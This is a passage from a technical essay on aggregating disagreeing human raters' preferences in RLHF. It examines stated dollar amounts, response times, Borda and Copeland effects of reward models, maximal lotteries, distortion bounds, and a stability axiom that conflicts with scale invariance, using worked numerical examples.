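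Full training runs on the labellers' data gave more modest results.

| Measure | DPO | Trained on stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, with each pair weighted by its stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences in substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for differences in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

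The new method was barely better at picking the preferred response, but it did better on the pairs that mattered more to the labellers and somewhat worse on style. Its Arena-Hard result improved by more than half, though both models lost to GPT-4 more than nine times out of ten.

All this supports using money to compare the strengths of one person's preferences. Whitfill and Slocum assume that utility is quasilinear in money, so a dollar is always worth the same to a given person. If that were true of everyone, dollars would be a common unit in Caradonna and Raines's sense. But before combining the labellers' data, Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's dollar amounts by that labeller's standard deviation (variance normalisation) to put the labellers on a common scale. This removes the dollar unit, so someone who would typically pay $10 for an improvement ends up with the same influence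 as someone who would typically pay ten cents.

They justify this step by pointing out that the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. But when people disagree, the choice of units can determine whose preference prevails, as it did with Cam's scores. Whitfill and Slocum can ignore this problem because they treat the labellers as sources of information about a single preference, the developer's, and say explicitly that they are not combining the preferences of a society. A developer who wants to represent all the labellers would have to address it, since in a separate check the labellers agreed with each other only about 67% of the time.

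Keeping the raw dollars would favour the rich. Suppose Ann and Ben would each pay $4 to get A instead of C, and Cam would pay $10 to get C instead of A. C wins by $10 to $8. If Cam is much richer and a dollar matters only half as much to Cam as to the others, Cam's $10 is equivalent to $5 of Ann's money, and A should win by $8 to $5. But this correction requires knowing how much a dollar matters to Cam compared with Ann, which is the kind of comparison that money was supposed to provide. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that later studies could give people a fixed budget to spend. Giving everyone the same total would remove the advantage of wealth, but it would also be another form of normalisation.

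Expressing utility in money can also go wrong when nobody is asked to state an amount. Economists often use a "money metric", the amount of money a person would need at some reference prices to be as well off as they are now. Caradonna and Raines give an example with three households, one of them twice as wealthy as each of the others, and two taxes that raise the same revenue. Adding money metrics favours the tax that spares the wealthy household. If the unit is an equal percentage increase in everything a household consumes, the other tax is better. They show that no common unit could justify adding these money metrics. In 1974, Paul Samuelson, who helped to develop money metrics, called adding them a "perversion".

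### Response time

Noticeable steps and stated amounts require extra work from raters, but software can easily record how long a rater takes to choose. People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options. The running total drifts at an average speed v, which is the difference in utility between the options. The person chooses the first option if the total reaches b and the second if it reaches −b, where b is larger for more cautious people.

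The chance of choosing the first option is 1/(1 + e^(−2bv)), as in the Bradley–Terry model, so we can infer only the product of b and v from choices. A rater with v = 1 and b = 1 and a rater with v = 2 and b = 0.5 both pick their favourite 88% of the time. But their average decision times are 0.76 and 0.19, so we can distinguish them by timing.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate the average preference of a group of anonymous raters, assuming that v varies between raters but b is the same for everyone. Suppose b is 1, Cam prefers C to A with v = 3, and Ann and Ben prefer A to C with v = 1 each. The average preference is then 1/3 in favour of C. But Cam can choose C at most 100% of the time, and Ann and Ben each choose it 12% of the time, so C wins only 41% of comparisons. A reward model that uses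 only choices will therefore rank A above C. Response times provide the missing information about preference strength, because Cam takes 0.33 on average and Ann and Ben each take 0.76.

Echenique and colleagues estimate the average preference by recording each choice as +1 or −1, multiplying it by a weight that depends on the response time t, and averaging the results. The weight is close to b/t for very fast answers and shrinks towards zero for slow ones. They prove that this gives the right answer on average for any mix of preferences, and that no other smooth weight does.

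The method also needs an estimate of the boundary b, which comes from the fastest answers, because very fast answers are rarer when the boundary is further away. As the amount of data grows, the estimates of b and of the average preference both converge to the true values, even if each rater makes only one choice. Choices alone can't identify the average preference, however many there are.

In simulations, the error of the choices-only method levelled off above zero, while the error of the new method kept falling. Echenique and colleagues also reanalysed 13,793 choices in which 98 people picked either a smaller reward today or a larger one later. They compared each method's estimate with the average of the participants' individual preferences, on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. The new method scored about 0.998 and the choices-only method about 0.993 to 0.994, which left little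 room for improvement. The experiment also can't show that equally fast choices by two people reflect equally strong preferences, because the individual preferences used as a benchmark were estimated from each person's choices alone.

How long a rater takes to decide depends on their caution, b, as well as the strength of their preference. With a utility difference of 0.5, a rater whose b is 1 takes 0.92 units of time on average, while a rater whose b is 2 takes 3.05. Echenique and colleagues show that if b varies between people, their estimate of it converges to the lowest value in the group. The method then treats everyone as if they were as hasty as the hastiest rater, and so underestimates the strength of cautious raters' preferences. If caution differs between known groups, developers can estimate b separately for each one.

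The model still assumes that the noise is the same for everyone. Suppose Cam's evidence is twice as noisy as Ann's, but Cam's v and b are also twice as large. Cam will then make the same choices as Ann, equally often and equally quickly, while caring twice as much. No amount of data on choices and times could reveal that difference. The unit therefore comes from the assumption about noise, just as the unit for Cam's utilities earlier came from an arbitrary choice of scale.

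*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) sorts each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger gaps in reward to those answered faster. Only the order of each rater's own times matters, so a slow reader's two-minute decision can indicate a strong preference if that person's other decisions took three minutes. In simulations where raters worked at different speeds, this method matched the Bradley–Terry model using 61 to 83% as much data. A method that used the times themselves, as if everyone worked at the same speed, did worse than one that ignored them.

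On real data, Kaufmann and colleagues found that response times were not a useful signal. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared model responses, with four judgements of each pair. The times may have been uninformative because the workers also had to rate the strength of each preference and explain it. Using the workers' own reports of whether a preference was slight or clear improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using the level of agreement among the four judgements improved it by 3.0 points. But agreement measures how many people prefer a response, not how much they care, so four people with a slight preference for a tidier layout would agree completely.

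Sorting each rater's times separately makes the method more robust, but it loses the comparison between people that a common unit was meant to provide. Ann's and Cam's fastest decisions each go to the top of their own list, whether or not they reflect equally strong preferences.

### Rough comparisons

A developer may not need an exact unit. Gerasimou (2020), in *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations*, asks people only questions such as "Do you prefer A to B more than you prefer B to C?" The answers rank each person's preference gaps by size. If the gap between two options ranks higher on Ann's list than on Cam's, Gerasimou counts Ann's preference as stronger.

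For Ann, the gap between A and C is the largest and gets 3 points, the gap between B and C gets 2, and the gap between A and B gets 1. Each response gets the points for the gap between it and the rater's worst response. Ann and Ben therefore give A 3 points, B 2 and C 0, while Cam gives C 3, B 2 and A 0. A and B tie with 6 points each, and C gets 3. The Borda count, which scores each response by how many others it beats, would give A 4 points, B 3 and C 2. B ties with A under the new rule because all three raters place B closer to their best response than to their worst.

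The method works only if everyone's list has the same number of distinct gaps, and it assumes that a given position means the same on every list. Gerasimou presents this assumption as a postulate, and argues that treating the lists unequally would be hard to justify when they contain all the available information. But positions can mislead. In one of Gerasimou's examples, where utilities are comparable, one person values three items at 53, 38 and 9, and another values them at 46, 33 and 21. The first person prefers the first item to the second by 15, and the other person does so by 13. But 15 is the smallest of the first person's three gaps, while 13 is the middle one of the other's, so the rule ranks the other person's preference as stronger.

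Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, accepts that some comparisons have no answer. He builds on Sen's question of whether the emperor Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. We can answer no without an exact unit. Sen proposed giving each person a range of weights and ranking one option above another only if its weighted total is larger for every combination of weights in those ranges. The ranking may be incomplete, but it compares far more pairs of options than the Pareto condition does.

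Pivato also argues that people compare different minds all the time. They judge whether they enjoy playing the piano more than they did as teenagers, or whether to start a therapy that will change what they want. If someone's personality changes enough, comparing their earlier and later selves is much like comparing two people. A sceptic could answer that people remember their earlier selves, whereas Ann has no memory of being Cam. This objection weakens the analogy, but it doesn't apply to decisions about therapy or education, where people judge a future self they can't remember.

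A range of weights can be enough to rule out a response. Suppose a developer puts Ann, Ben and Cam on the 0-to-1 scale, gives Ann and Ben a weight of 1 each, and is confident only that Cam's weight should be between 0.5 and 1.5. If Cam's weight is k, the totals are 2 for A, 1.2 + 0.6k for B and k for C. Both A and B beat C for every k in the range. The choice between A and B remains open, because A wins if k is below 1.33 and B wins if it is above. The Pareto condition can't rank any of these pairs, since Cam disagrees with Ann and Ben about all of them. C has the highest total only if k is above 3. A developer who thought that possible, perhaps because Cam has the illness that the prompt is about, would need a wider range and couldn't rule out C.

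## The view that rankings are enough

A developer who can't settle on a unit, or even on a range of weights, could ask raters only which response they prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. Most RLHF already does this. Some theorists endorse this approach because a person's ranking stays the same whatever units we choose for their utilities. But a reward model fitted to choices also reflects some of the strength of people's preferences, because how strongly people feel affects how consistently they choose.

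### What a reward model does with disagreement

Suppose raters compare pairs of responses to one prompt, and let P(y, z) be the share of comparisons between y and z in which they choose y. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that this share is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The rewards are trained so that these predictions best fit the actual shares. When raters disagree, there may be no rewards that fit every pair.

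Halpern and colleagues prove what the best fit looks like under ideal conditions: unlimited choices, a separate adjustable reward for each response, and pairs made up of two independent draws from the same pool of responses. At the best fit, a small change to one reward can't improve matters, so the derivative of the training loss is zero. For each response y, this gives

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y, z),

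where both averages are over responses z from the pool. The right-hand side is y's Borda score, the chance that a random rater prefers y to a random response. The left-hand side depends on y only through r(y), and it rises when r(y) rises. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo published the equation in 1929, in a paper on tournament results, and Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues later restated the result for RLHF.

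If Ann, Ben and Cam always choose the response they prefer, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by two choices to one. The best-fitting rewards are 0.47 for A, 0 for B and −0.47 for C. Under these rewards, A would get 61% of choices against B and 72% against C. The actual share is 67% in both cases, which is the average of the two predictions.

Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of responses with high Borda scores relative to the original model. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that DPO, which trains the language model directly on the choices, follows the same order.

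Real training departs from the ideal conditions. A neural network can't adjust each reward separately, so it can violate even the Pareto condition, which says that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response must rank higher. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that this can happen when rewards are a linear function of fixed features. Some developers also ask several people about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win.

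Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that something similar happens when only one person judges each pair. Every recorded share is then 0 or 1, and a response that won all its comparisons gets the highest reward. They think this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice. But the "majority" behind each win is a single rater, so a different sample of raters might have produced a different winner.

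### Noise as a hidden unit

People don't always choose the response they prefer. If the Bradley–Terry model holds for each rater separately, a rater whose utilities for two responses differ by 1 chooses the preferred one 73% of the time. This rate rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and almost 100% for a difference of 10.

Suppose two raters prefer response X to response Y by 2 each, and a third prefers Y by 10. The differences add up to 2 + 2 − 10 = −6, so Y has the higher total utility. But the average chance of choosing X is

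(0.881 + 0.881 + 0.00005)/3 = 0.587,

so X gets the higher reward. The third rater could care a thousand times more without changing this, because a chance can't fall below zero. The strong preference has saturated.

Dividing everybody's utilities by the same number leaves the sign of the total unchanged, but it can change which response wins.

| Differences in utility, X minus Y | Sum | Average chance of choosing X | Higher reward |
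|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, −100 | −60 | 0.67 | X |
| 2, 2, −10 | −6 | 0.59 | X |
| 0.5, 0.5, −2.5 | −1.5 | 0.44 | Y |

When utility differences are small, σ(t) is close to 1/2 + t/4, so averaging people's choice probabilities is nearly the same as adding their utilities. When the differences are large, each probability is close to 0 or 1, and averaging amounts to counting votes. Standard training is somewhere between the two, depending on how strong people's preferences are compared with the noise in their choices.

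The noise in raters' choices therefore serves as the unit of utility. A utility difference of 2 means a preference twice as large as the noise, and the model assumes the noise is the same size for everyone. If it isn't, a rater with strong preferences who clicks carelessly can appear to care less than a careful rater with mild preferences. Methods based on response times depend on the same assumption.

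Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user. One type gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average, but DPO ranks the first one highest. Doubling the noise in everyone's choices moves the second response above the first, although nobody's rewards have changed. The pool matters too. With the original noise, the second response beats the first if the third makes up 2% of the pool and loses to it if the third makes up 4%. (Near-copies of a response can distort the Borda count in a similar way.)

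### The case for using only the order

Defenders of rankings can accept all this and conclude that developers should remove whatever information about intensity remains. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia argue in *Policy Aggregation* (2024) that adding people's rewards gives results that depend on arbitrary units, and they prefer methods whose results don't change with the units.

Ordinal rules also make exaggeration harder. With raw scores, Cam can gain influence by moving the slider to its ends, but a vote for C counts the same however strong a preference Cam claims. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a model chooses between two responses at a time, nobody can gain by lying if a separate vote settles each pair and extra votes for a response never make the model less likely to choose it.

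They also show that pooled RLHF comes close to such a vote, provided utilities are linear in known features and the model faces the same pairs during and after training. On average, everyone does as well as if the model picked a random labeller for each pair and copied that person's choice. If labellers always choose what they prefer, they have no reason to lie.

This protection weakens when a rule has to pick one response out of three or more, because a rater who can't exaggerate a preference can still misreport the order. Under the Borda count, A leads B by 4 points to 3. If Cam pretends to like B best, A and B tie at 4 points each, which gives Cam a chance of avoiding A.

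Copying a random labeller can also lower welfare. In the example with X and Y, the model would give X 59% of the time. Compared with a coin toss, this lowers the three raters' combined utility by 6 × 0.087 = 0.52, whereas always giving Y would raise it by 3. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to the share of achievable welfare that random copying can lose. In the worst cases, a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite.

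They didn't find this pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems or model responses, and the losses in those datasets were limited. But they measured how strongly each participant cared by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to that person's choices. Anyone who cared a great deal but chose erratically would have counted as nearly indifferent, so the data can't rule out strongly affected minorities whose choices were erratic.

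### Ranking policies by how many others each person likes less

Alamdari and colleagues want to use voting rules to choose a policy, meaning a complete way of behaving, for an agent that acts over many steps. Each person could in principle rank all the policies, but there are far too many to list. They therefore treat each policy as a point in a geometric shape, where the point's coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. A policy's rank for a person is then the share of the shape's volume made up of policies that the person likes less.

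With one prompt and three responses, the possible policies form a triangle. Its corners are the policies that always give A, B or C, and every other point is a mixture of these. Ann prefers "always A" to the whole triangle, "always B" to exactly 60% of it, and "always C" to none of it. Adding up these shares across the three raters, the equivalent of a Borda count, gives 2 for A, 1.8 for B and 1 for C.

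These totals match those of the range-normalised sum because, with three responses, the share of the triangle that the middle response beats always equals its score on the 0-to-1 scale. The two methods differ for mixtures. For Ann, a policy that tosses a coin between A and B scores 0.8 on that scale but beats 90% of the triangle. For Cam, the same policy scores 0.3 but beats only 15%.

The rule uses only the order of policies, but that order includes Ann's preferences over gambles, so the rule takes them into account without needing a unit for her utility. It still compares people, because a tenth of the triangle counts equally whether Ann or Cam likes it less.

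The same geometry supports rules that protect individuals. The proportional veto core lets any x% of people veto about x% of the policies. For example, 60% of people could block the chosen policy if they all preferred the same 41% of policies to it. Quantile fairness favors a policy that ranks high for everyone. For Ann, Ben and Cam, "always B" has the highest minimum rank, because each of them prefers it to 60% of the triangle.

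Alamdari and colleagues ran experiments comparing the fairness of policies chosen by several rules, and quantile fairness did especially well. Their approach also had advantages over rules that maximise a measure of total welfare, which depend on the units of people's rewards. The experiments judged policies on fairness, so they don't show that people would get more of what they want on average. Alamdari and colleagues also prove that some of the voting rules are hard to compute, and use integer programming to make them practical.

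Language models raise another difficulty. If the triangle becomes a shape with a thousand corners, nearly all of its volume consists of policies that mix many responses, and each rater finds these policies about equally good. A response then beats almost all of them if the rater considers it better than average, and almost none if the rater considers it worse. The Borda version turns into a count of how many raters find a response better than average, and that average depends on which thousand responses the developer included.

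### Lotteries that no majority would replace

Majority voting doesn't need a unit of intensity either, but it can produce cycles, where majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A maximal lottery deals with this by assigning probabilities to responses instead of choosing a single one. To compare two lotteries, we draw a response from each, ask a random person which is better, and see which lottery wins more often. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery beats it.

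If one response beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always gives that response. If the majority preferences form a cycle, it chooses among the responses at random. Suppose A beats B by 60% to 40%, B beats C by 70% to 30%, and C beats A by 55% to 45%. The lottery then gives A with probability 4/7, B with probability 1/7 and C with probability 2/7. Compared with always giving B, the lottery wins by 20 points when it gives A and loses by 40 points when it gives C. These average out to a tie because 4/7 × 20 equals 2/7 × 40. The lottery also ties with always giving A and with always giving C.

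Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a lottery. It replaces the reward model with a model of people's pairwise preferences. The policy plays a game against another policy, usually a version of itself, and the winner is whichever produces the response people are more likely to prefer. Training aims for an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its policy.

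Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, proved that Nash learning leads to maximal lotteries if people choose at random when they are indifferent. They also compared a method of this kind with standard RLHF on a small language model, using 2,048 simulated choices between favourite colours.

| Simulated population | Standard RLHF | Maximal-lottery method |
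|---|---|---|
| Two people prefer red, then green, then blue; three prefer blue, then red, then green | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The same people, choosing only between red and blue | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Three people whose preferences form a circle | Always green | Each colour about a third of the time |

RLHF picks red in the first case because red's Borda count is 7 and blue's is 6, even though three of the five people like blue best. In the circle, nothing in the rankings favoured green over the others, so RLHF picked it by accident. The experiment used only three one-word answers, so it confirms the theory but doesn't show how the methods compare on real prompts.

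Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite a theorem by Brandl and Brandt, who found conditions under which maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies a version of Arrow's requirements. The theorem assumes that a person's ranking of the responses determines how they rank lotteries. Under this assumption, Ann would have to be indifferent between B and a coin toss between A and C, because each has an even chance of giving her the better response. But her utility is 0.6 for B and 0.5 on average for the coin toss. The theorem therefore leaves out how strongly each person prefers one response to another, even before it combines preferences across people.

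In the example with X and Y, the maximal lottery always picks X, whether the third rater's preference for Y is 10 or 10,000. People who think such numbers can't be compared won't see this as a problem. But if X would badly harm the third rater and give the other two only a slightly tidier layout, the third rater might expect more from a fair rule.

### What anonymous choices cannot show

Even a developer who wants to take intensity into account may be unable to recover it from choices. Two responses each get half the choices if everyone is indifferent between them, but also if half the population strongly prefers one and half strongly prefers the other. Halpern and colleagues point out that with one comparison per person, these two populations produce the same data. A developer who wanted to avoid divisive responses, for example by maximising the product of utilities, could not identify them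 from this data.

The same data may not even show which response is better on average. Suppose 68.4% of people prefer X by 1 and the rest prefer Y by 10. X and Y each get half the choices, although Y is better by about 2.5 on average. If we swap X and Y, the choices still split evenly, but X is now better by the same amount. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous choices.

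Knowing more about who chose what can help. If we asked each person the same question twice, and their errors were independent, indifferent people would contradict themselves half the time, while people with strong preferences would rarely do so. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole mix of preferences in the population.

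Shirali and colleagues use pairs of choices by the same person to estimate how much people's preferences vary, then use that estimate to approximately correct DPO. If every type of user judges every pair, a version of DPO finds the right policy given enough data, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no such direct method can learn from the rest. Developers who want to use all the data would have to train a separate reward model for each type, which takes more resources.

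Shirali and colleagues also argue that the average is the natural objective, because choices don't reveal where each person's zero lies, and only a weighted sum gives the same ranking wherever the zeros are set. This rules out the Nash product and maximin. But the argument only shifts each type's rewards up or down and never rescales them. The model has already fixed the units by giving all types the same noise. Without that assumption, a weighted sum would be as arbitrary as it was for Harsanyi.

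They illustrate the difference with a survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. The Borda count ranked the third of the four answers highest, although each political group ranked it only second or third. The fourth answer, "not at all likely", had the highest average reward. To calculate that average, they inferred each group's rewards from how often its members gave each answer, again assuming the same noise for every group. The survey therefore shows that the two rules can disagree on realistic data, but it doesn't show that the average measures how much each group cared.

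### How much average utility a developer can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how bad the consequences can be. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the average utility that was possible. They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a rater chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β is the same for everyone and a larger β means less noise.

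If each person makes one choice, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

however many people take part. Nash learning achieves this limit. Suppose people choose a response worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time. Then β is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34. For large β, the results are as follows.

| Method | No penalty for leaving the original model | Policy must stay close to the original model |
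|---|---|---|
| Any method, one choice per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Standard RLHF | At least about β, at most a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β |

The limit comes from populations in which weak preferences hide strong ones. With β at 4.6, suppose that 2.3% of people get a utility of 1 from response A and nothing from any other response, while everyone else gets nothing from A and 0.01 from each of the others. Each response is then equally likely to win any comparison, so no method can pick out A from these comparisons except by luck. But A's average utility is 0.023, 2.34 times the others' average of 0.0098. This happens because σ is steepest near zero, so a small preference changes the shares by more per unit of utility than a large one does.

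RLHF does worse when its policy must stay close to the original model, because it can get rare comparisons wrong. If nearly all the data compare responses A and B with a third response C, the rewards can fit those comparisons well but rank A and B wrongly. This ranking matters most when the original model rarely gives C, because the policy must then mostly give A or B. The loss has no limit if developers choose the pairs in certain correlated ways. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF does better when the responses being compared come from the original model itself, which is closer to common practice.

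All these bounds assume comparable utilities. The range from 0 to 1 sets a ceiling on utilities but doesn't normalise each person's range. In the example, most people's utilities never rise above 0.01, so under the theory some people can care a hundred times more than others. The shared β makes such comparisons meaningful, because equally consistent choices then count as equally strong preferences. A ratio of averages also needs a meaningful zero. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities would change nobody's choices, but it would reduce the ratio in the example from 2.34 to 1.01.

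A sceptic about comparing preference intensities between raters can therefore dismiss distortion as a measure of something that doesn't exist. The bounds matter to developers who care about average utility but collect only choices, because they show that Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee than RLHF, though RLHF could still do better on a typical prompt.

### Following the majority to find the average

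Choices can show which response is better on average, given a further assumption about how preferences vary. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. This means that for every group whose preferences differ from the average in one direction, an equally large group differs by the same amount in the opposite direction.

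Suppose two responses are equally good on average. By symmetry, people who lean towards one balance those who lean towards the other, and each response gets half the choices. If we raise everyone's utility for one response, everyone becomes more likely to choose it, and its share rises above half. So the response that gets most of the choices is also the better one on average.

Standard training can still go wrong under this assumption when it fits many comparisons with one set of parameters. Aouad and colleagues show that, for comparisons with normally distributed features, it produces a weighted average of people's preferences in which those who choose most consistently get the least weight. As someone's preferences become very strong, their weight approaches zero. The sign estimator changes the training loss to count how often the reward model ranks a pair differently from the rater, regardless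 of the size of the gap in reward. They use a smooth approximation of this loss because it is hard to minimise directly.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, received a summary of a real person's survey answers and estimated that person's chance of preferring one answer to another, for 43,834 pairs. From these chances, the researchers calculated each simulated person's utilities and the population's average. The reward model's direction was 63 degrees away from the true average with standard training and 41 degrees away with the sign estimator. The model ranked about 12% of pairs differently from the average with standard training and about 8% with the sign estimator.

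The simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the sign estimator tolerates some violations of it. It also did better than an algorithm that sorted people into two, three or five groups and fitted a reward model to each, even though that algorithm used data on who made each choice. However, the "true average" in this test was built from choice probabilities, with the same amount of noise for every simulated person. The test shows that the sign estimator recovers an average in those units, but not whether the units are right.

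Symmetry is least plausible when raters' stakes differ most. The two raters who prefer X by 2 and the one who prefers Y by 10 have an average difference of −2, which favors Y, and they deviate from that average by 4, 4 and −8. The sign estimator still picks X, the majority's choice, as standard training does. A prompt about a rare illness could easily produce a similar split, because the answer matters a great deal to a few patients while many other raters mildly prefer a different style.

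## What should happen when a nearly indifferent rater is added

Some raters may prefer a different style so mildly that they give the responses nearly equal scores. It seems reasonable that a rater's influence should shrink as their preferences weaken, but under several of the rules it doesn't.

Suppose only Ann and Cam have rated the three responses. The range-normalised sum then picks B. Ben is then added, and he scores A, B and C at 50.2, 50.12 and 50. His scores differ by at most 0.2 points, but the gaps between them are in the same proportion as Ann's, so on the 0-to-1 scale they become 1, 0.6 and 0.

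| | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Cam, same range | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | B |
| Ann, Cam and Ben, same range | 2 | 1.8 | 1 | A |
| Ann and Cam, raw scores | 60 | 112 | 140 | C |
| Ann, Cam and Ben, raw scores | 110.2 | 162.12 | 190 | C |

Adding Ben, whose scores span only 0.2 points, changes the winner of the range-normalised sum from B to A. It also changes the policy with the largest Nash product from always giving B to giving A one time in six. The order under the raw sum stays the same. If Ben had ranked the responses in reverse, again with a spread of 0.2 points, C would have won the range-normalised sum with 2 against 1.8 for B.

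The missing requirement is a stability axiom. Suppose a group strictly prefers x to y, and a newcomer has the utility function u. The axiom requires that for some positive number ε, however small, adding the newcomer with utilities ε·u does not make the group prefer y to x, though it may produce a tie. The raw sum meets this axiom because, if x leads by m points and the newcomer prefers y by d points under u, any ε below m/d keeps x ahead. The range-normalised sum fails it because dividing by the newcomer's range cancels ε.

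### The conflict with scale invariance

No rule that ignores units can satisfy the stability axiom if it also ranks all the responses without cycles and respects unanimous preferences. To see why, suppose person 1 ranks three responses x, x′, y from best to worst, and person 2 ranks them y, x, x′.

When person 1 is alone, the Pareto condition puts x above y. If we add person 2 with faint enough preferences, then by stability y still can't rank above x. Under scale invariance, multiplying person 2's utilities back up to their original size doesn't change the ranking. So y can't rank above x when both people have their original utilities.

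We can also start with person 2, who prefers y to x, and add person 1 with faint preferences. By the same reasoning, x can't rank above y, so the two responses must tie. Person 1 also prefers x′ to y, and person 2 prefers y to x′, so x′ ties with y as well. Therefore x and x′ tie with each other. But both people prefer x to x′, so the Pareto condition puts x above x′, which is a contradiction.

Without a common unit of preference intensity, a rule can't distinguish a nearly indifferent new rater from a passionate one. If a nearly indifferent new rater can't reverse the group's preference, no new rater can, and the rule sides with whoever was counted first in every dispute. But the order in which we count raters shouldn't matter, so every dispute between these two raters has to end in a tie.

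The derivation doesn't use independence, equal treatment or gambles. Even dictatorship, the one rule that Arrow's theorem allows, fails here. If person 1 dictates whenever present, the ranking of x and y reverses when a nearly indifferent person 1 joins person 2.

Majority voting satisfies the axiom, since one extra vote can turn a one-vote lead into a tie but can't reverse it. With persons 1 and 2, however, it makes x tie with y and y tie with x′ while x beats x′. A reward model that gives each response a single number can't reproduce this pattern. Ranking responses only when everyone agrees also avoids the contradiction, but leaves y unranked against the other two.

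The Nash product can sometimes give little influence to a rater who likes all the answers about equally, when zeros aren't set at each person's worst response. Suppose Ben's zero is a refusal, which Ben scores at 0, while Ann and Cam keep their old zeros. Ben's gains from A, B and C are then 50.2, 50.12 and 50, which differ by less than half a percent, so the best policy is still to give B every time. Multiplying Ben's gains by 500 wouldn't change those percentages, so the product still ignores units. This doesn't work for a rater who thinks every answer is only slightly better than a refusal. If Ben scored the refusal at 49.98, the gains would be 0.22, 0.14 and 0.02, and the best policy would include A again.

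### The jump at total indifference

However much we shrink Ben's 0.2-point spread, the normalised totals stay at 2 for A and 1.8 for B as long as the spread is above zero. At zero, the formula divides zero by zero, so the rule needs a special case. Peitler and Schlag give a completely indifferent person a utility of 0 for every response, while Dhillon (1998), in *Extended Pareto rules and relative utilitarianism*, leaves that person out of the sum. Either way, B wins again. On a slider that records whole points, a rater who gives every response 50 therefore has no influence, but changing one of those scores to 51 gives the rater as much influence as Cam.

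The jump comes from discarding the size of people's utilities. We can flatten any utility function towards a constant without changing the preference it represents (Schenone, 2020, *Final topology for preference spaces*). Total indifference is therefore a limit of every preference, including preferences that are exact opposites. Huang (2009), in *Is a continuous rational social aggregation impossible on continuum spaces?*, gives the example of utilities x/n for options x between 0 and 1. A larger x is better for every n, so the preference never changes, but as n grows the utilities approach zero, which represents total indifference.

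Huang argues that a rule can combine people's preferences into a collective utility function that changes smoothly, and that such jumps appear only afterwards, when we keep the order of the collective utilities and discard their size. In Ben's case the jump happens earlier, because the range-normalised sum discards the size of his utilities before adding them.

To build a smooth rule, Huang gives each option a utility based on how much of the space of options the person ranks below it, then averages these utilities across people. Regions of options that the person finds equally good don't count, so someone who is indifferent over most of the space gets a nearly flat utility function and has little influence. This measures indifference without a common unit, but it does so by how many distinctions a person makes, and Ben makes as many as Ann.

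### Continuity in the theory of social choice

The stability axiom is close to continuity, the requirement that small changes in people's preferences should cause only small changes in the collective preference. Economists have studied continuity since Graciela Chichilnisky's work around 1980. She showed that it can conflict with treating everyone alike and with unanimity, which here means that if everyone has the same preference, the group has it too. *Topological social choice* (Lauwers, 1999) surveys the results.

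In the simplest case, people have preferences over combinations of two goods, and an arrow of length one shows the direction in which each person would most like to move. The possible preferences therefore form a circle. Suppose two people start with the same arrow and turn together through a full circle. Unanimity requires the collective arrow to turn once too. Now suppose one person makes the full turn first and the other makes it afterwards. We can gradually deform this movement into the first, so continuity requires the collective arrow to make the same number of turns. But the rule treats both people alike, so each person contributes the same whole number of turns, and the total must be even, which contradicts the single turn that unanimity requires.

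The proof depends on the hole in the middle of the circle. If arrows could have any length up to one, they would fill the disc, and averaging them would meet all three requirements. Giving every arrow the same length, much like giving every rater the same range, rules out the faint preferences that would fill the hole.

Lauwers defends continuity by arguing that a collective choice shouldn't be too sensitive to errors in reporting or observing preferences. The range-normalised sum is very sensitive to such errors, since swapping Ben's scores for A and C, a change of 0.2 points each, changes the winner from A to C. But Lauwers also calls the requirement controversial, because its strength depends on which preferences count as close. If no two preferences count as close, every rule is continuous.

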